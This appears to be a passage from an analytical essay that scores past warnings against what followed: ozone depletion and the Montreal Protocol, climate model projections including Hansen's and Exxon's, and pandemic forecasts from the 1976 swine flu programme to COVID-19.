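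On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused three senators' request to honour the promise, saying the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone over a band of the northern hemisphere that includes most of the United States and Europe had fallen by 1.7 to 3% between 1969 and 1986, after allowing for natural changes. Nine days later DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs.

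The timing of DuPont's decision suggests that the panel's findings changed it and that the prospect of substitutes made it affordable. DuPont had refused the senators only three weeks earlier, which a company eager to force its customers to switch would hardly have done, and the replacements were not yet in large-scale production in March 1988. The common explanation that DuPont had a profitable replacement ready is partly right. CFCs brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue, many firms could make them, and DuPont was better placed than most to sell the more expensive chemicals that would follow.

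Lead additives and asbestos also had substitutes, but their makers kept fighting, so substitutes alone do not explain why this warning fared better than the earlier ones. It may have mattered more that DuPont could expect to sell the CFC replacements itself. The replacements also appeared partly because governments threatened to act, so a firm that says it has no alternative may only lack a reason to look for one.

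According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), manufacturers replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which also deplete ozone, and with HFCs, which do not but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs as well. The amendment will avoid an estimated 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100, according to the 2022 scientific assessment.

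### The world avoided

To estimate what the treaty prevented, scientists take a computer model of the atmosphere that reproduces the observed ozone record and run it twice, once with actual emissions and once with the emissions they think would have occurred without a treaty. The second run is known as the "world avoided", and the difference between the two runs is the estimate of the harm averted.

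Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues published the best-known simulation of a world without the treaty in 2009. They assumed that production of ozone-depleting substances would have grown by 3% a year. In their model, the world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer. In 2015, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues looked at a shorter period and found that without the treaty the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold winter of 2011.

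Estimating the health effects also requires calculating how ozone affects ultraviolet exposure and how that exposure affects disease. In 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty and its amendments would prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

These models combine well-tested chemistry with untested assumptions about emissions. Growth of 3% a year for 80 years multiplies emissions by 10.6 (1.03⁸⁰), whereas growth of 1% multiplies them by 2.2. The larger figure also requires people to keep buying more CFCs for decades while sunburn and skin cancer soar. Some governments would surely have acted even without a treaty, so Newman's 67% measures the harm of never acting, which is greater than the harm the treaty prevented. The health figures also depend on how much time people would have spent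 in the sun. The estimates for the first few decades are more secure because they depend less on guesses about behaviour, though even those complicate any tally of past warnings.

A more modest calculation avoids most of this guesswork. In NOAA's account of the 2026 ozone hole, which averaged 9.6 million square miles, Newman estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (10 to 20%) larger if ozone-depleting chemicals in the atmosphere were still at their 2000 peak. We also know without relying on a model that the hazard was real because, unlike in the case of the year-2000 computer bug, the damage had begun before people did much to prevent it.

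### Recovery

The ozone layer is healing slowly because CFCs are long-lived. Modern estimates of their lifetimes, about 50 years for CFC-11 and 100 for CFC-12, are within the range that Molina and Rowland gave in 1974. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to levels before the hole. It also repeats the 2022 assessment's projection that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

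The next full assessment report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Some recent forecasts put recovery later than the 2022 forecasts did. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers expect the hole to recover by the 2070s. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that industrial emissions and space debris could delay global recovery by up to a decade.

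The industrial emissions occur largely because the treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that governments allowed this exemption on the assumption that only 0.5% of the feedstock produced would escape. The 2022 assessment had already found that emissions of these substances were higher than expected.

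The size of the hole in any one year is a poor measure of progress. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with peak ozone loss more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Chlorine levels had barely changed, but the polar vortex was unusually strong in 2026 and kept a larger area cold enough for the clouds to form.

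## Global warming

CFCs trap heat as well as destroying ozone, but carbon dioxide from fossil fuels causes most of the warming. Scientists had estimated its effect before anyone made a CFC refrigerator. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius, a Swedish chemist, calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise the world's average temperature by 5 to 6 °C. He thought the doubling would take 3,000 years. In 1938 Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, used records from about 200 weather stations to show that the world had warmed by 0.005 °C a year over the previous half-century, and he attributed 0.003 °C of that to carbon dioxide. Neither man meant his work as a warning, since Arrhenius looked forward to a milder climate and Callendar thought the warmth would hold off the next ice age.

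The warnings came after Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide in Hawaii and Antarctica in 1957 and found it rising much faster than Arrhenius had expected. In 1965 scientific advisers told President Lyndon Johnson that emissions by 2000 could cause "measurable and perhaps marked" changes in climate, as Peterson, Connolley and Fleck recount in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (2008). In 1979 a panel of the US National Research Council under Jule Charney, a pioneer of climate modelling, estimated that doubled carbon dioxide would eventually bring 1.5 to 4.5 °C of warming. The foreword to the panel's report included the warning that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C for the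 same doubling, which is within Charney's range.

On 23 June 1988, James Hansen of NASA told a Senate committee that he was 99% confident that the world's warming was not a chance fluctuation. He also presented temperature projections, which researchers have since compared with observed temperatures.

### Scoring the projections

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues scored 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They found 14 of them in 11 papers by searching for papers that gave both a series of future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels behind it. The other three were the main projections from the first three IPCC reports. They selected projections by what the papers contained, not by how accurate the projections proved, so this sample avoids the hindsight that affects the list of seven cases. However,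 the 17 projections are not 17 separate warnings, because Hansen's group produced five of them.

The simpler test compares the projected rate of warming with the observed rate, from publication until 2017 or the end of the projection. The team called the two consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero. Ten of the 17 projections passed, four overestimated the warming, and three underestimated it.

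A model can fail this test because its physics is wrong or because people emitted more or less than the modellers assumed. To separate the two, the team used radiative forcing. This is the change that something such as added carbon dioxide makes to the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it sends back to space, in watts per square metre. For carbon dioxide that rises from a concentration *C*₀ to *C*, a standard formula gives:

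forcing = 5.35 × ln(*C*/*C*₀)

A doubling therefore produces 5.35 × 0.693 ≈ 3.7 watts per square metre. The implied transient response is the warming per unit of forcing, scaled up to a doubling:

implied transient response = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing)

"Transient" means the oceans have not finished warming, so the figure is lower than the eventual warming Charney's panel estimated. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

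The team also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no change. The average was 0.69, so a typical projection missed the observed trend by about 30%. Scoring above 0 is easy, because any forecast of warming less than twice what occurred does so. It was harder in the early 1970s, when the world seemed to have been cooling for decades.

### Hansen's three scenarios

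Hansen ran the same model with three assumptions about emissions. The warming rates below come from the economist Ross McKitrick, a critic of the study, and the skill scores come from Hausfather and colleagues. The observed warming rate for 1988 to 2017 was 0.18 to 0.20 °C per decade, depending on the temperature record.

| Scenario | Assumption | Projected warming per decade | Skill on temperature | Skill on implied response |
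|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fast growth, which Hansen expected to prove too high | 0.30 °C | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | The middle course, "perhaps the most plausible" | 0.28 °C | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | Drastic cuts, with forcing roughly level after 2000 | 0.12 °C | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Scenario B overstated the warming by about 54%, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than the real forcing did. Dividing one by the other compares the model's implied response with the observed one:

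1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21

For each unit of forcing, the model warmed about 21% more than the world did, a difference within the uncertainty of the measurements. Wrong inputs account for more than half of Hansen's error. Some of the rest probably came from his model's high sensitivity. If carbon dioxide doubled, the model would eventually warm by 4.2 °C, near the top of Charney's range.

Hansen's figures for carbon dioxide were close, but he overestimated methane and halocarbons, the family of chemicals that includes CFCs. The Montreal Protocol cut CFCs sharply, so his projection was too warm partly because people acted on Molina and Rowland's warning.

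Scenario C has the best temperature score of the three, although nobody made the cuts it assumed. It also has the worst score for implied response. When forcing levels off, the oceans keep warming for years, and the calculation attributes that delayed warming to very little new forcing. Fast-growing forcing, as in scenario A, has the opposite effect. The correction therefore works well only when the assumed forcing grows at roughly the real rate.

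### Whether the correction flatters the forecasters

McKitrick objects first to the observed trend. Mount Pinatubo's eruption cooled the early 1990s, which made the warming since 1988 look steeper, and El Niño, a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific, also affected the trend. When he removed both effects, the trend fell from 0.20 to 0.15 °C per decade, and only scenario C still matched. This adjustment would be reasonable for a model without volcanoes, but Hansen had included eruptions in scenarios B and C, so removing Pinatubo from the observations alone makes the comparison uneven. By McKitrick's own test, the adjusted and unadjusted trends do not differ significantly.

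His more serious objection is to regressing temperature on forcing. Each year's forcing builds on the last, while temperature, in his analysis, fluctuates around a trend. Regressing one on the other can produce results that look far more precise than they are. When he used year-to-year changes instead, the observations were compatible with responses from below zero to implausibly high, so almost any model would have passed. He concludes that the records are too short to test a model's sensitivity. He may be right that the published margins are too narrow. But he also concedes that his alternative removes much of the information in the data, and the models' predictions were about decades, not changes from one year to the next.

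Nic Lewis, who commented on McKitrick's draft, pointed out that the early models counted only carbon dioxide. Since 1970, total forcing has grown over 50% faster than forcing from carbon dioxide alone, so a model that got both carbon dioxide and temperature right must have been too sensitive by at least that much. Hausfather and colleagues largely agree. Several 1970s models responded too strongly because they ignored the time the oceans take to warm, but leaving out the other gases offset this error. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection scored 0.91 on temperature but 0.41 on the implied response to forcing.

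Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, accepts that it is not obvious how to correct for forcing, partly because nobody knows exactly how much industrial haze has cooled the planet. Schmidt co-wrote the study and works at the NASA institute that built Hansen's model, so he was partly evaluating his colleagues' work. However, the team published its data and code, and McKitrick's trend figures matched theirs. In a comment under the post, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. repeated an objection from 2008 that contradictory projections cannot all be right. They can all be "consistent" with observations in the study's sense, which requires only that chance and measurement error could explain the gap between projection and observation.

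With the correction, five projections that had failed on temperature passed, but Mitchell's, which had passed, failed, and the average skill score stayed at 0.69. The case for the models' general reliability does not depend on the correction, because ten projections matched observations without it, and the others included both overestimates and underestimates of warming.

Whether it is fair to remove errors in emissions from the test depends on what the forecaster claimed. Another commenter on Schmidt's post compared Hansen to a doctor who estimates the risk of smoking one pack a day or two. If the patient smokes a pack and a half, the doctor was not wrong. This is a good defence of a conditional forecast, but not of a headline that leaves out the condition. Most of the projections assumed too much carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million. McKitrick reasonably complains that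 the IPCC kept overstating it after 1990 and that many writers call the highest scenario "business as usual". Someone who puts unrealistically high emissions into a sound model will exaggerate the danger, and a test that removes errors in emissions will not detect this.

### Sea level

Sea-level forecasts have to predict how oceans and ice respond to warming, so they can go wrong in more ways. In 2025, Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues compared a 1996 IPCC projection with about 30 years of satellite measurements. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the IPCC's most likely figure for the period was a rise of almost 8 centimetres, and the sea rose by 9.

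The IPCC underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, a larger error than the one in its total, so it must have overestimated other contributions by about 1 centimetre. Scientists at the time knew little about how warm seawater melts the Antarctic ice from below, and Greenland's glaciers also flowed into the sea faster than they had foreseen. The worst forecasts of flooding depend on ice sheets collapsing, and ice sheets are the part of the problem that the IPCC got most wrong, by predicting too little ice loss.

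A later comparison suggests that the projections have no consistent bias. *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* (Camargo, Malagón-Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested the IPCC's regional projections for 2007 to 2022. With natural variability filtered out, the observations fell within the projected 90% range over 96% of the ocean's area. This time the projections tended to overestimate the contribution from water added to the sea, including melted ice.

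### Exxon's own projections

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected every warming projection they could find in documents by Exxon scientists from 1977 to 2003. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five published papers, and scored them by Hausfather's methods. Ten of the 16 (63%) matched the warming that followed. Counting each graph or table once, however many scenarios it contained, gives a higher figure of 83% (10 of 12).

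Exxon's scientists projected an average of 0.20 °C of warming per decade, close to the 0.19 °C average of academic and government projections. Exxon's earliest projection, from 1977, overshot by so much that a forecast of no change would have been closer, while one from 1985 scored 99% on temperature. The company's scientists also estimated when the human effect would stand out from natural variation. Their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced in 1995 that it had detected the effect.

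Exxon's best-known graph, from a confidential briefing in 1982, scored 82% on temperature. It implied that 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would make the world 1.3 °C warmer than 450 would. The extra forcing is 5.35 × ln(600/450) ≈ 1.54 watts per square metre, so the response to a doubling would be:

3.7 × 1.3 / 1.54 ≈ 3.1 °C

This response is too strong, and the graph scored only 37% on that test. As with Mitchell's projection, errors that partly cancelled each other helped the graph.

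In public, the company said something different. A 1988 internal memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said projections of future climate rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation." His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013. Fossil-fuel companies' lobbying resembled that of the tobacco and lead industries in this respect.

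Exxon's scientists published some of the projections in journals, took others from outside research, and built most of their models with academics, so the documents do not show that Exxon had secret knowledge of the climate. Two of the paper's three authors had also given expert advice to people suing oil companies. The comparison is still informative about the warning because Exxon stood to lose if the projections were right. It is therefore hard to argue that activism or a wish for research grants produced its scientists' figures, which agreed with other scientists' figures.

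### The cooling warning

In 1997 Raymond also reminded an audience that in the 1970s some of the "prophets of doom" about warming had predicted an ice age. The comparison is useful because scientists in the same field issued both warnings at about the same time, and only the warning about warming proved right.

Some evidence supported the fear of cooling. Mitchell had shown in 1963 that the world's average temperature had been falling since the 1940s. Satellites then recorded more snow and ice in the northern hemisphere, and severe winters followed in Asia and North America in 1972 and 1973. Reid Bryson, a climatologist at the University of Wisconsin, blamed the cooling on dust and smoke from human activity, which reflect sunlight. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that a fourfold increase in such particles, which they said "cannot be ruled out as a possibility", might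 be enough to start an ice age.

Critics soon found that their model overestimated the cooling from particles and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide. It warmed by only 0.8 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, compared with 2.0 to 2.4 °C in other models of the decade. Gavin Schmidt attributes this mainly to the model leaving out how the stratosphere adjusts to extra carbon dioxide and how water vapour absorbs sunlight. Schneider corrected the work in 1975, and a projection he published with Starley Thompson in 1981 scored 0.76.

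Rasool and Schneider's paper is also among the 17 that Hausfather and colleagues scored. It projected too little warming and got the lowest temperature score, 0.19, which implies that it projected roughly a fifth of the warming that occurred. So the most famous cooling paper contained a projection of slight warming, and the ice age depended on a large increase in pollution that the paper treated only as possible.

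Peterson and colleagues counted the papers published between 1965 and 1979 that dealt with the climate of the coming decades. They found 7 that pointed to cooling, 44 that pointed to warming and 20 that were neutral. Other researchers cited the cooling papers 325 times by 1983 and the warming papers 2,043 times. The count is loose, because it treats a paper that estimated the effect of doubled carbon dioxide as pointing to warming even if the paper made no forecast. But it is good evidence that climate scientists never agreed on a coming ice age. As a group, 24 leading climatologists surveyed after the harsh winter of 1976–77 also leaned towards expecting slight warming.

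Anyone who relied on recent temperatures to choose between the two warnings in 1975 would have chosen wrongly, because temperatures had been falling. The case for warming rested on physics and on Keeling's measurements of rising carbon dioxide. The cooling theory was weaker because its supporters had to assume a large rise in particles. Closer study also showed that the southern hemisphere was warming. In 1978 Hansen's group tested its model on the haze from the 1963 eruption of Mount Agung, a volcano in Bali, and reproduced the size and timing of the cooling that followed. The particles did cool the planet, but the group concluded that greenhouse gases had become the stronger influence.

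### Forecasts of social catastrophe

Journalists and popular authors made much bolder claims about cooling than the scientists did. Newsweek's 1975 article *The Cooling World* reported an "almost unanimous" view that cooling would reduce harvests for the rest of the century, but none of the four scientists it quoted by name predicted future temperatures. In *The Cooling* (1976), Lowell Ponte warned of billions of deaths by 2050. In his preface to the book, Bryson wrote that he could accept very few of its pages without question. *Hothouse Earth* (1975), which warned of warming instead, described both polar ice caps melting.

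Nobody has scored forecasts of famine, mass migration or the collapse of states the way Hausfather's team scored forecasts of temperature, and many are too vague to score. An Exxon memo from the late 1970s, for instance, contains a forecast of "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050" but no indication of how large an effect would have to be to count as dramatic. A famine forecast can also be wrong even when the temperature forecast behind it is right, because it depends on further predictions about crops, irrigation, trade and what governments do when harvests fail. Ehrlich correctly predicted that the world's population would keep growing fast, but he was wrong about the famines he thought would follow.

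Climate scientists correctly warned that emissions would heat the planet, and they were roughly right about how fast. This precedent is narrower than people sometimes assume, because it provides little evidence about the reliability of people who predict the end of civilization, whether from warming or any other cause. Forecasts of human extinction from AI also depend on a long series of steps, few of which anyone can yet measure.

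Governments have accepted the warning about climate change but have not settled how much to do about it, and the United States has recently reversed part of its response. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered the country's second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty on limiting warming, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to revoke its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for its limits on car emissions. The proposal cited a new Department of Energy report that McKitrick had co-written. The agency revoked the finding in February 2026, but it based the final decision mainly on its reading of the Clean Air Act, not on a new assessment of the climate.

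## Influenza, COVID-19 and pandemic warnings

Climate warnings concern a trend that can be checked against temperature records after a decade or two, but pandemics come suddenly and at irregular intervals, and in the years between them the people who expect the next one look like alarmists. Most of these people are virologists and public health officials, and their record is mixed. In 1976 they persuaded the American government to vaccinate the country against an epidemic that never came. In 2005 a senior official said bird flu could kill up to 150 million people. But members of the same professions also warned about coronaviruses from bats twelve years before COVID-19.

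Influenza viruses change a little from year to year, and most people keep some immunity from earlier infections. Occasionally a strain appears with surface proteins that few living people have encountered. If it also spreads easily from person to person, it can cause a pandemic.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, a crowded army training camp in New Jersey, began to fall ill. According to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), the state's chief epidemiologist suspected influenza. His laboratory found that season's usual strain in the recruits' samples, but some also contained a virus it could not identify. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) recognised this virus as swine flu, a relative of the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19. One infected recruit, who had refused to go to hospital, had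 died after an overnight hike.

Army investigators identified twelve more sick soldiers, all of whom survived. None of those they questioned had been near pigs, so the virus must have passed between people. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) estimates from antibodies in blood samples that about 230 recruits were infected. The last known patient entered hospital on 9 February, and nobody isolated the virus outside the camp.

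Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, give four reasons why experts still expected a pandemic:

1. A new strain typically appeared in a few people late in one flu season and caused an epidemic in the next.
2. Pandemics seemed to come every eleven years (1946, 1957, 1968), so another was nearly due.
3. Old strains seemed to return after sixty or seventy years, and it was almost sixty years since 1918.
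4. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic.

All four rested on very few cases. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne had explained the eleven-year cycle in the New York Times on 13 February, but the cycle held only if the outbreak of 1946–47 counted as a pandemic. Walter Dowdle, CDC's laboratory chief in 1976, argues in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006) that it does not, because the virus had changed too little. Without that outbreak, the gaps between pandemics since 1890 were 28, 39 and 11 years. He also finds solid evidence that only one type of flu virus had ever returned naturally.

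The fourth argument suffered from a selection effect. This strain was discovered because of a bet, but laboratories had usually learned of a new strain because it was already causing an epidemic. They would probably have missed one that infected a few hundred people and died out.

On 10 March CDC's director, David Sencer, met the agency's vaccine advisers. According to Neustadt and Fineberg's chapter *Sencer Decides*, most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent but did not argue about the odds at the meeting. They agreed that manufacturers should start making vaccine at once, since it grows in hens' eggs and the season's egg supply was about to end. Russell Alexander, of the University of Washington, thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million bodies. He asked at what point the government should stop preparing to inject everybody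 and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered.

Sencer's staff had discussed stockpiling the day before and rejected it because a vaccine takes two weeks to produce immunity, while flu makes people ill within days of infection and can cross the country by air. One official also imagined the scandal if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. But Alexander had also asked what evidence should change the plan, and the speed of flu is not an answer to that question. In a memorandum to his superiors, Sencer described the choice as "go or no go" and wrote of "a strong possibility" of widespread swine flu, a phrase that is hard to reconcile with odds of 2 to 20 percent.

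On 24 March President Gerald Ford met a group of experts, who voted unanimously for mass vaccination. He then asked Congress for $135 million to pay for it. Over the following weeks the case for a pandemic grew weaker. By early April three months had passed without any sign of the virus spreading elsewhere. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. In April and May an American team polled 15 scientists, who put the chance of further swine flu outbreaks at 10%. Officials had never settled what evidence should lead them to stop the programme. Sencer later said that they reconsidered it three times, the last time when they suspended it.

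Vaccination began in October. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, say it reached 45 million people in ten weeks, while Hansen and Tickner give 40 million. Officials halted it on 16 December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. By then CDC had reports of 107 cases and six deaths. CDC's *Historical Vaccine Concerns* puts the added risk at about 1 case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies 400 to 450 extra cases. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter.

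Hansen and Tickner class the programme as a regulatory false positive, one of only four they could confirm, but doubt that the decision was clearly wrong given what people knew. A rough calculation supports them. The mild pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States about $3.9 billion and 33,000 lives. If another like it had a 10% chance of happening, the expected loss was $390 million and 3,300 lives. The programme cost roughly $225 million, including the lawsuits, so it was worth the money if it could have prevented most of that loss. If the chance was 2%, the expected loss was $78 million, and the programme was not worth the money.

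Sencer and Millar, who helped run the programme, argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. Kilbourne also defended immediate vaccination decades later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. The calculation is a good reason to make the vaccine, but a much weaker reason to inject it in October. By then nobody had detected the virus for eight months, including a winter in the southern hemisphere, and the odds of a pandemic must have been well below 10%.

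One warning from that spring looks better in hindsight. In April, experts at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting urged extreme caution about making live vaccines from the Fort Dix virus, in case the vaccines spread the virus. A year later, an old human flu virus of the same subtype, identical to a laboratory strain from 1950–51, spread worldwide. Dowdle thinks it was probably released through human negligence.

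### Bird flu and the forecast of 2005

From 2003 the H5N1 strain of bird flu spread through Asian poultry, and it killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. On 29 September 2005 the United Nations appointed David Nabarro, a British doctor at WHO, to coordinate its response. He told reporters he was "almost certain there will be another pandemic soon" (CIDRAP News, 2005). He said it could kill from 5 million to 150 million people, depending on how the world responded.

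WHO quickly distanced itself from the higher figure and advised countries to prepare for 7.4 million deaths. According to NZ Herald's *WHO plays down bird flu warning*, scientists' predictions ranged from less than 2 million to 360 million. The highest estimate was at least 180 times the lowest, which suggests the experts mostly did not know how many people would die. The death toll depended on how deadly the virus would remain after adapting to people, which nobody could measure in advance.

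H5N1 has not adapted in that way. WHO's *Cumulative number of confirmed human cases for avian influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) gives 997 cases and 478 deaths from 2003 to March 2026. Deaths fell from 282 in 2003–09 to 10 in 2020–24. The 48% death rate among confirmed cases probably overstates the true rate, since laboratories test only a small fraction of possible cases, according to Our World in Data's *Track confirmed human cases of H5N1 “bird flu” since 1997*. In Indonesia 168 of 200 confirmed patients died, compared with 1 of 71 in the United States. Different strains and American testing of farm workers with mild symptoms may each explain part of that gap.

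In October and November 2026 American authorities reported five more cases, in Washington State and Oregon. Four of the five were workers on dairy farms with infected cattle, according to a European health agency's summary reproduced in Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026). One of them, who had other health problems, died on 1 November. WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) calls this the first reported death after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings. It reports no evidence of spread between people and rates the risk to the general public as low.

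The forecast that H5N1 would "soon" spread readily between people failed, but the virus remains a concern because it now infects cattle as well as birds, which gives it more chances to adapt to mammals. Nabarro also made a broader claim early in 2006, when he said in UN News' *As wild fowl spread avian flu over continents* that the next pandemic might be due to H5N1 "or to some other influenza virus". A different influenza virus did cause a pandemic less than four years after his first press conference, and it killed far fewer people than the minimum he had given.

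### The pandemic of 2009

That virus was a new strain of H1N1, also called swine flu, which laboratories first identified in California in April 2009. On 11 June, WHO declared a pandemic, the first since 1968 (Congressional Research Service, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*). In May, Christophe Fraser and colleagues had estimated from early Mexican data that the virus killed about 0.4% of the people it infected, which would have made it roughly as severe as the 1957 pandemic.

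In July Britain's chief medical officer published planning figures of 3,100 to 65,000 deaths, and the country recorded 457. In August President Obama's science advisers described a plausible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, and the CDC later estimated about 12,500. Officials presented the high figures as scenarios to plan for, which is a fair defence of the 65,000, but each death toll was below even the lowest figure in its range.

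The early estimate of the death rate was too high mainly because doctors had counted the severe cases first. The CDC eventually estimated that 61 million Americans had fallen ill, which put the death rate at about 0.02%, a twentieth of the early estimate. Many older people also turned out to have some immunity from related viruses they had caught when young.

Laboratories worldwide confirmed about 18,500 deaths from the 2009 flu pandemic. That count is far too low, because most people who die of flu are never tested. In 2012 Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated 284,500 deaths, with a range of 151,700 to 575,400. Ordinary flu kills a similar number of people in a year, but most of them are old, whereas about 80% of those who died in this pandemic were under 65.

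In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights body that is not part of the European Union, accused WHO of overstating the danger. Its rapporteur, the British politician Paul Flynn, complained of wasted public money and needless fear, and asked whether drug companies had influenced the decision. WHO had given critics some grounds for suspicion. It had kept the names of its emergency advisers secret, and shortly before the declaration it had removed a phrase about "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics on its website.

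WHO's review committee, which had met to examine the alleged false alarm, replied in May 2011. Its chairman was Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the history of the 1976 programme. The committee criticised the secrecy and the inconsistent descriptions, and said that WHO should have measured severity as well as spread. But it found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decision, and pointed out that none of the critics had produced any. It also warned that the world was "ill-prepared to respond to a severe influenza pandemic" or any comparable emergency. COVID-19 proved this warning correct nine years later.

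### Warnings before COVID-19

In 2003 severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a disease caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, killed 774 people before health workers contained it. In an October 2007 review of the research, Vincent Cheng and three colleagues at the University of Hong Kong wrote that the large reservoir of similar viruses in horseshoe bats, together with the habit of eating exotic mammals in southern China, "is a time bomb". They thought that SARS or another new virus could emerge from animals or laboratories. The closest known relatives of the COVID-19 virus live in horseshoe bats, but investigators still disagree about whether it reached people in Wuhan from animals or from a laboratory.

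This warning was much more specific than Nabarro's and had better evidence, since a virus of the same family had already jumped to people and killed some of them. It named the kind of virus and its host, but gave no date or probability. People now quote it because it proved right, but other virologists were warning about other viruses. In 2018, WHO's list of research priorities covered seven groups of known diseases, including Ebola, Lassa fever and Zika, as well as a "Disease X" that nobody had yet identified. Coronaviruses were one of the seven groups, but someone reading the list in 2018 could not have known that they would matter most.

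The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel set up by WHO and the World Bank, published *A World at Risk* in September 2019. The report described "a very real threat" of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. Three months later, Chinese officials reported the first cluster of COVID-19 cases in Wuhan. WHO estimates that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. Excess deaths are those above the number expected from earlier years, so they include people who died because hospitals were full. Countries officially reported about 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths over the same period.

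The Board was right about the kind of danger and, by coincidence, about the timing. The death toll it gave was several times higher than the actual toll for those two years, but the Board was describing a possible severe pandemic, not forecasting the next one. Its warning also came only three months ahead, which left governments no time to build anything.

Planners made a worse mistake about which disease to prepare for. Britain's 2017 register of national risks allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic flu, but only about 100 from a new infectious disease other than flu. Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. People had also drawn the wrong lesson from SARS. SARS patients were most infectious once visibly ill, so isolating the sick could stop the disease, whereas people with COVID-19 often passed the virus on before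 they had symptoms.

Rankings of national preparedness also did poorly. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, compiled by American research groups and the Economist Intelligence Unit, scored 195 countries. The United States came first and Britain second. Both then had many excess deaths, while New Zealand, in 35th place, had fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. The compilers had emphasised that no country was fully prepared, and a high rank among unprepared countries means little. The index covered laboratories, plans and hospitals, but could not measure whether leaders would use them or the public would cooperate. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues found in 2022 that infection rates were linked to trust in government and in other people, but had no meaningful link with such scores. A 2023 study, several of whose authors had helped to produce the index, adjusted for the age of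 each population and for unreported deaths, and found that higher-scoring countries had done somewhat better.

Some people did act on the warnings. After SARS, and after the related disease MERS appeared in 2012, researchers in the United States worked out how to stabilise the protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells. The makers of the first two American COVID-19 vaccines used that method, which is partly why they could begin trials within months. The death toll does not show how much harm this work prevented.

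### Scoring a warning about a recurring hazard

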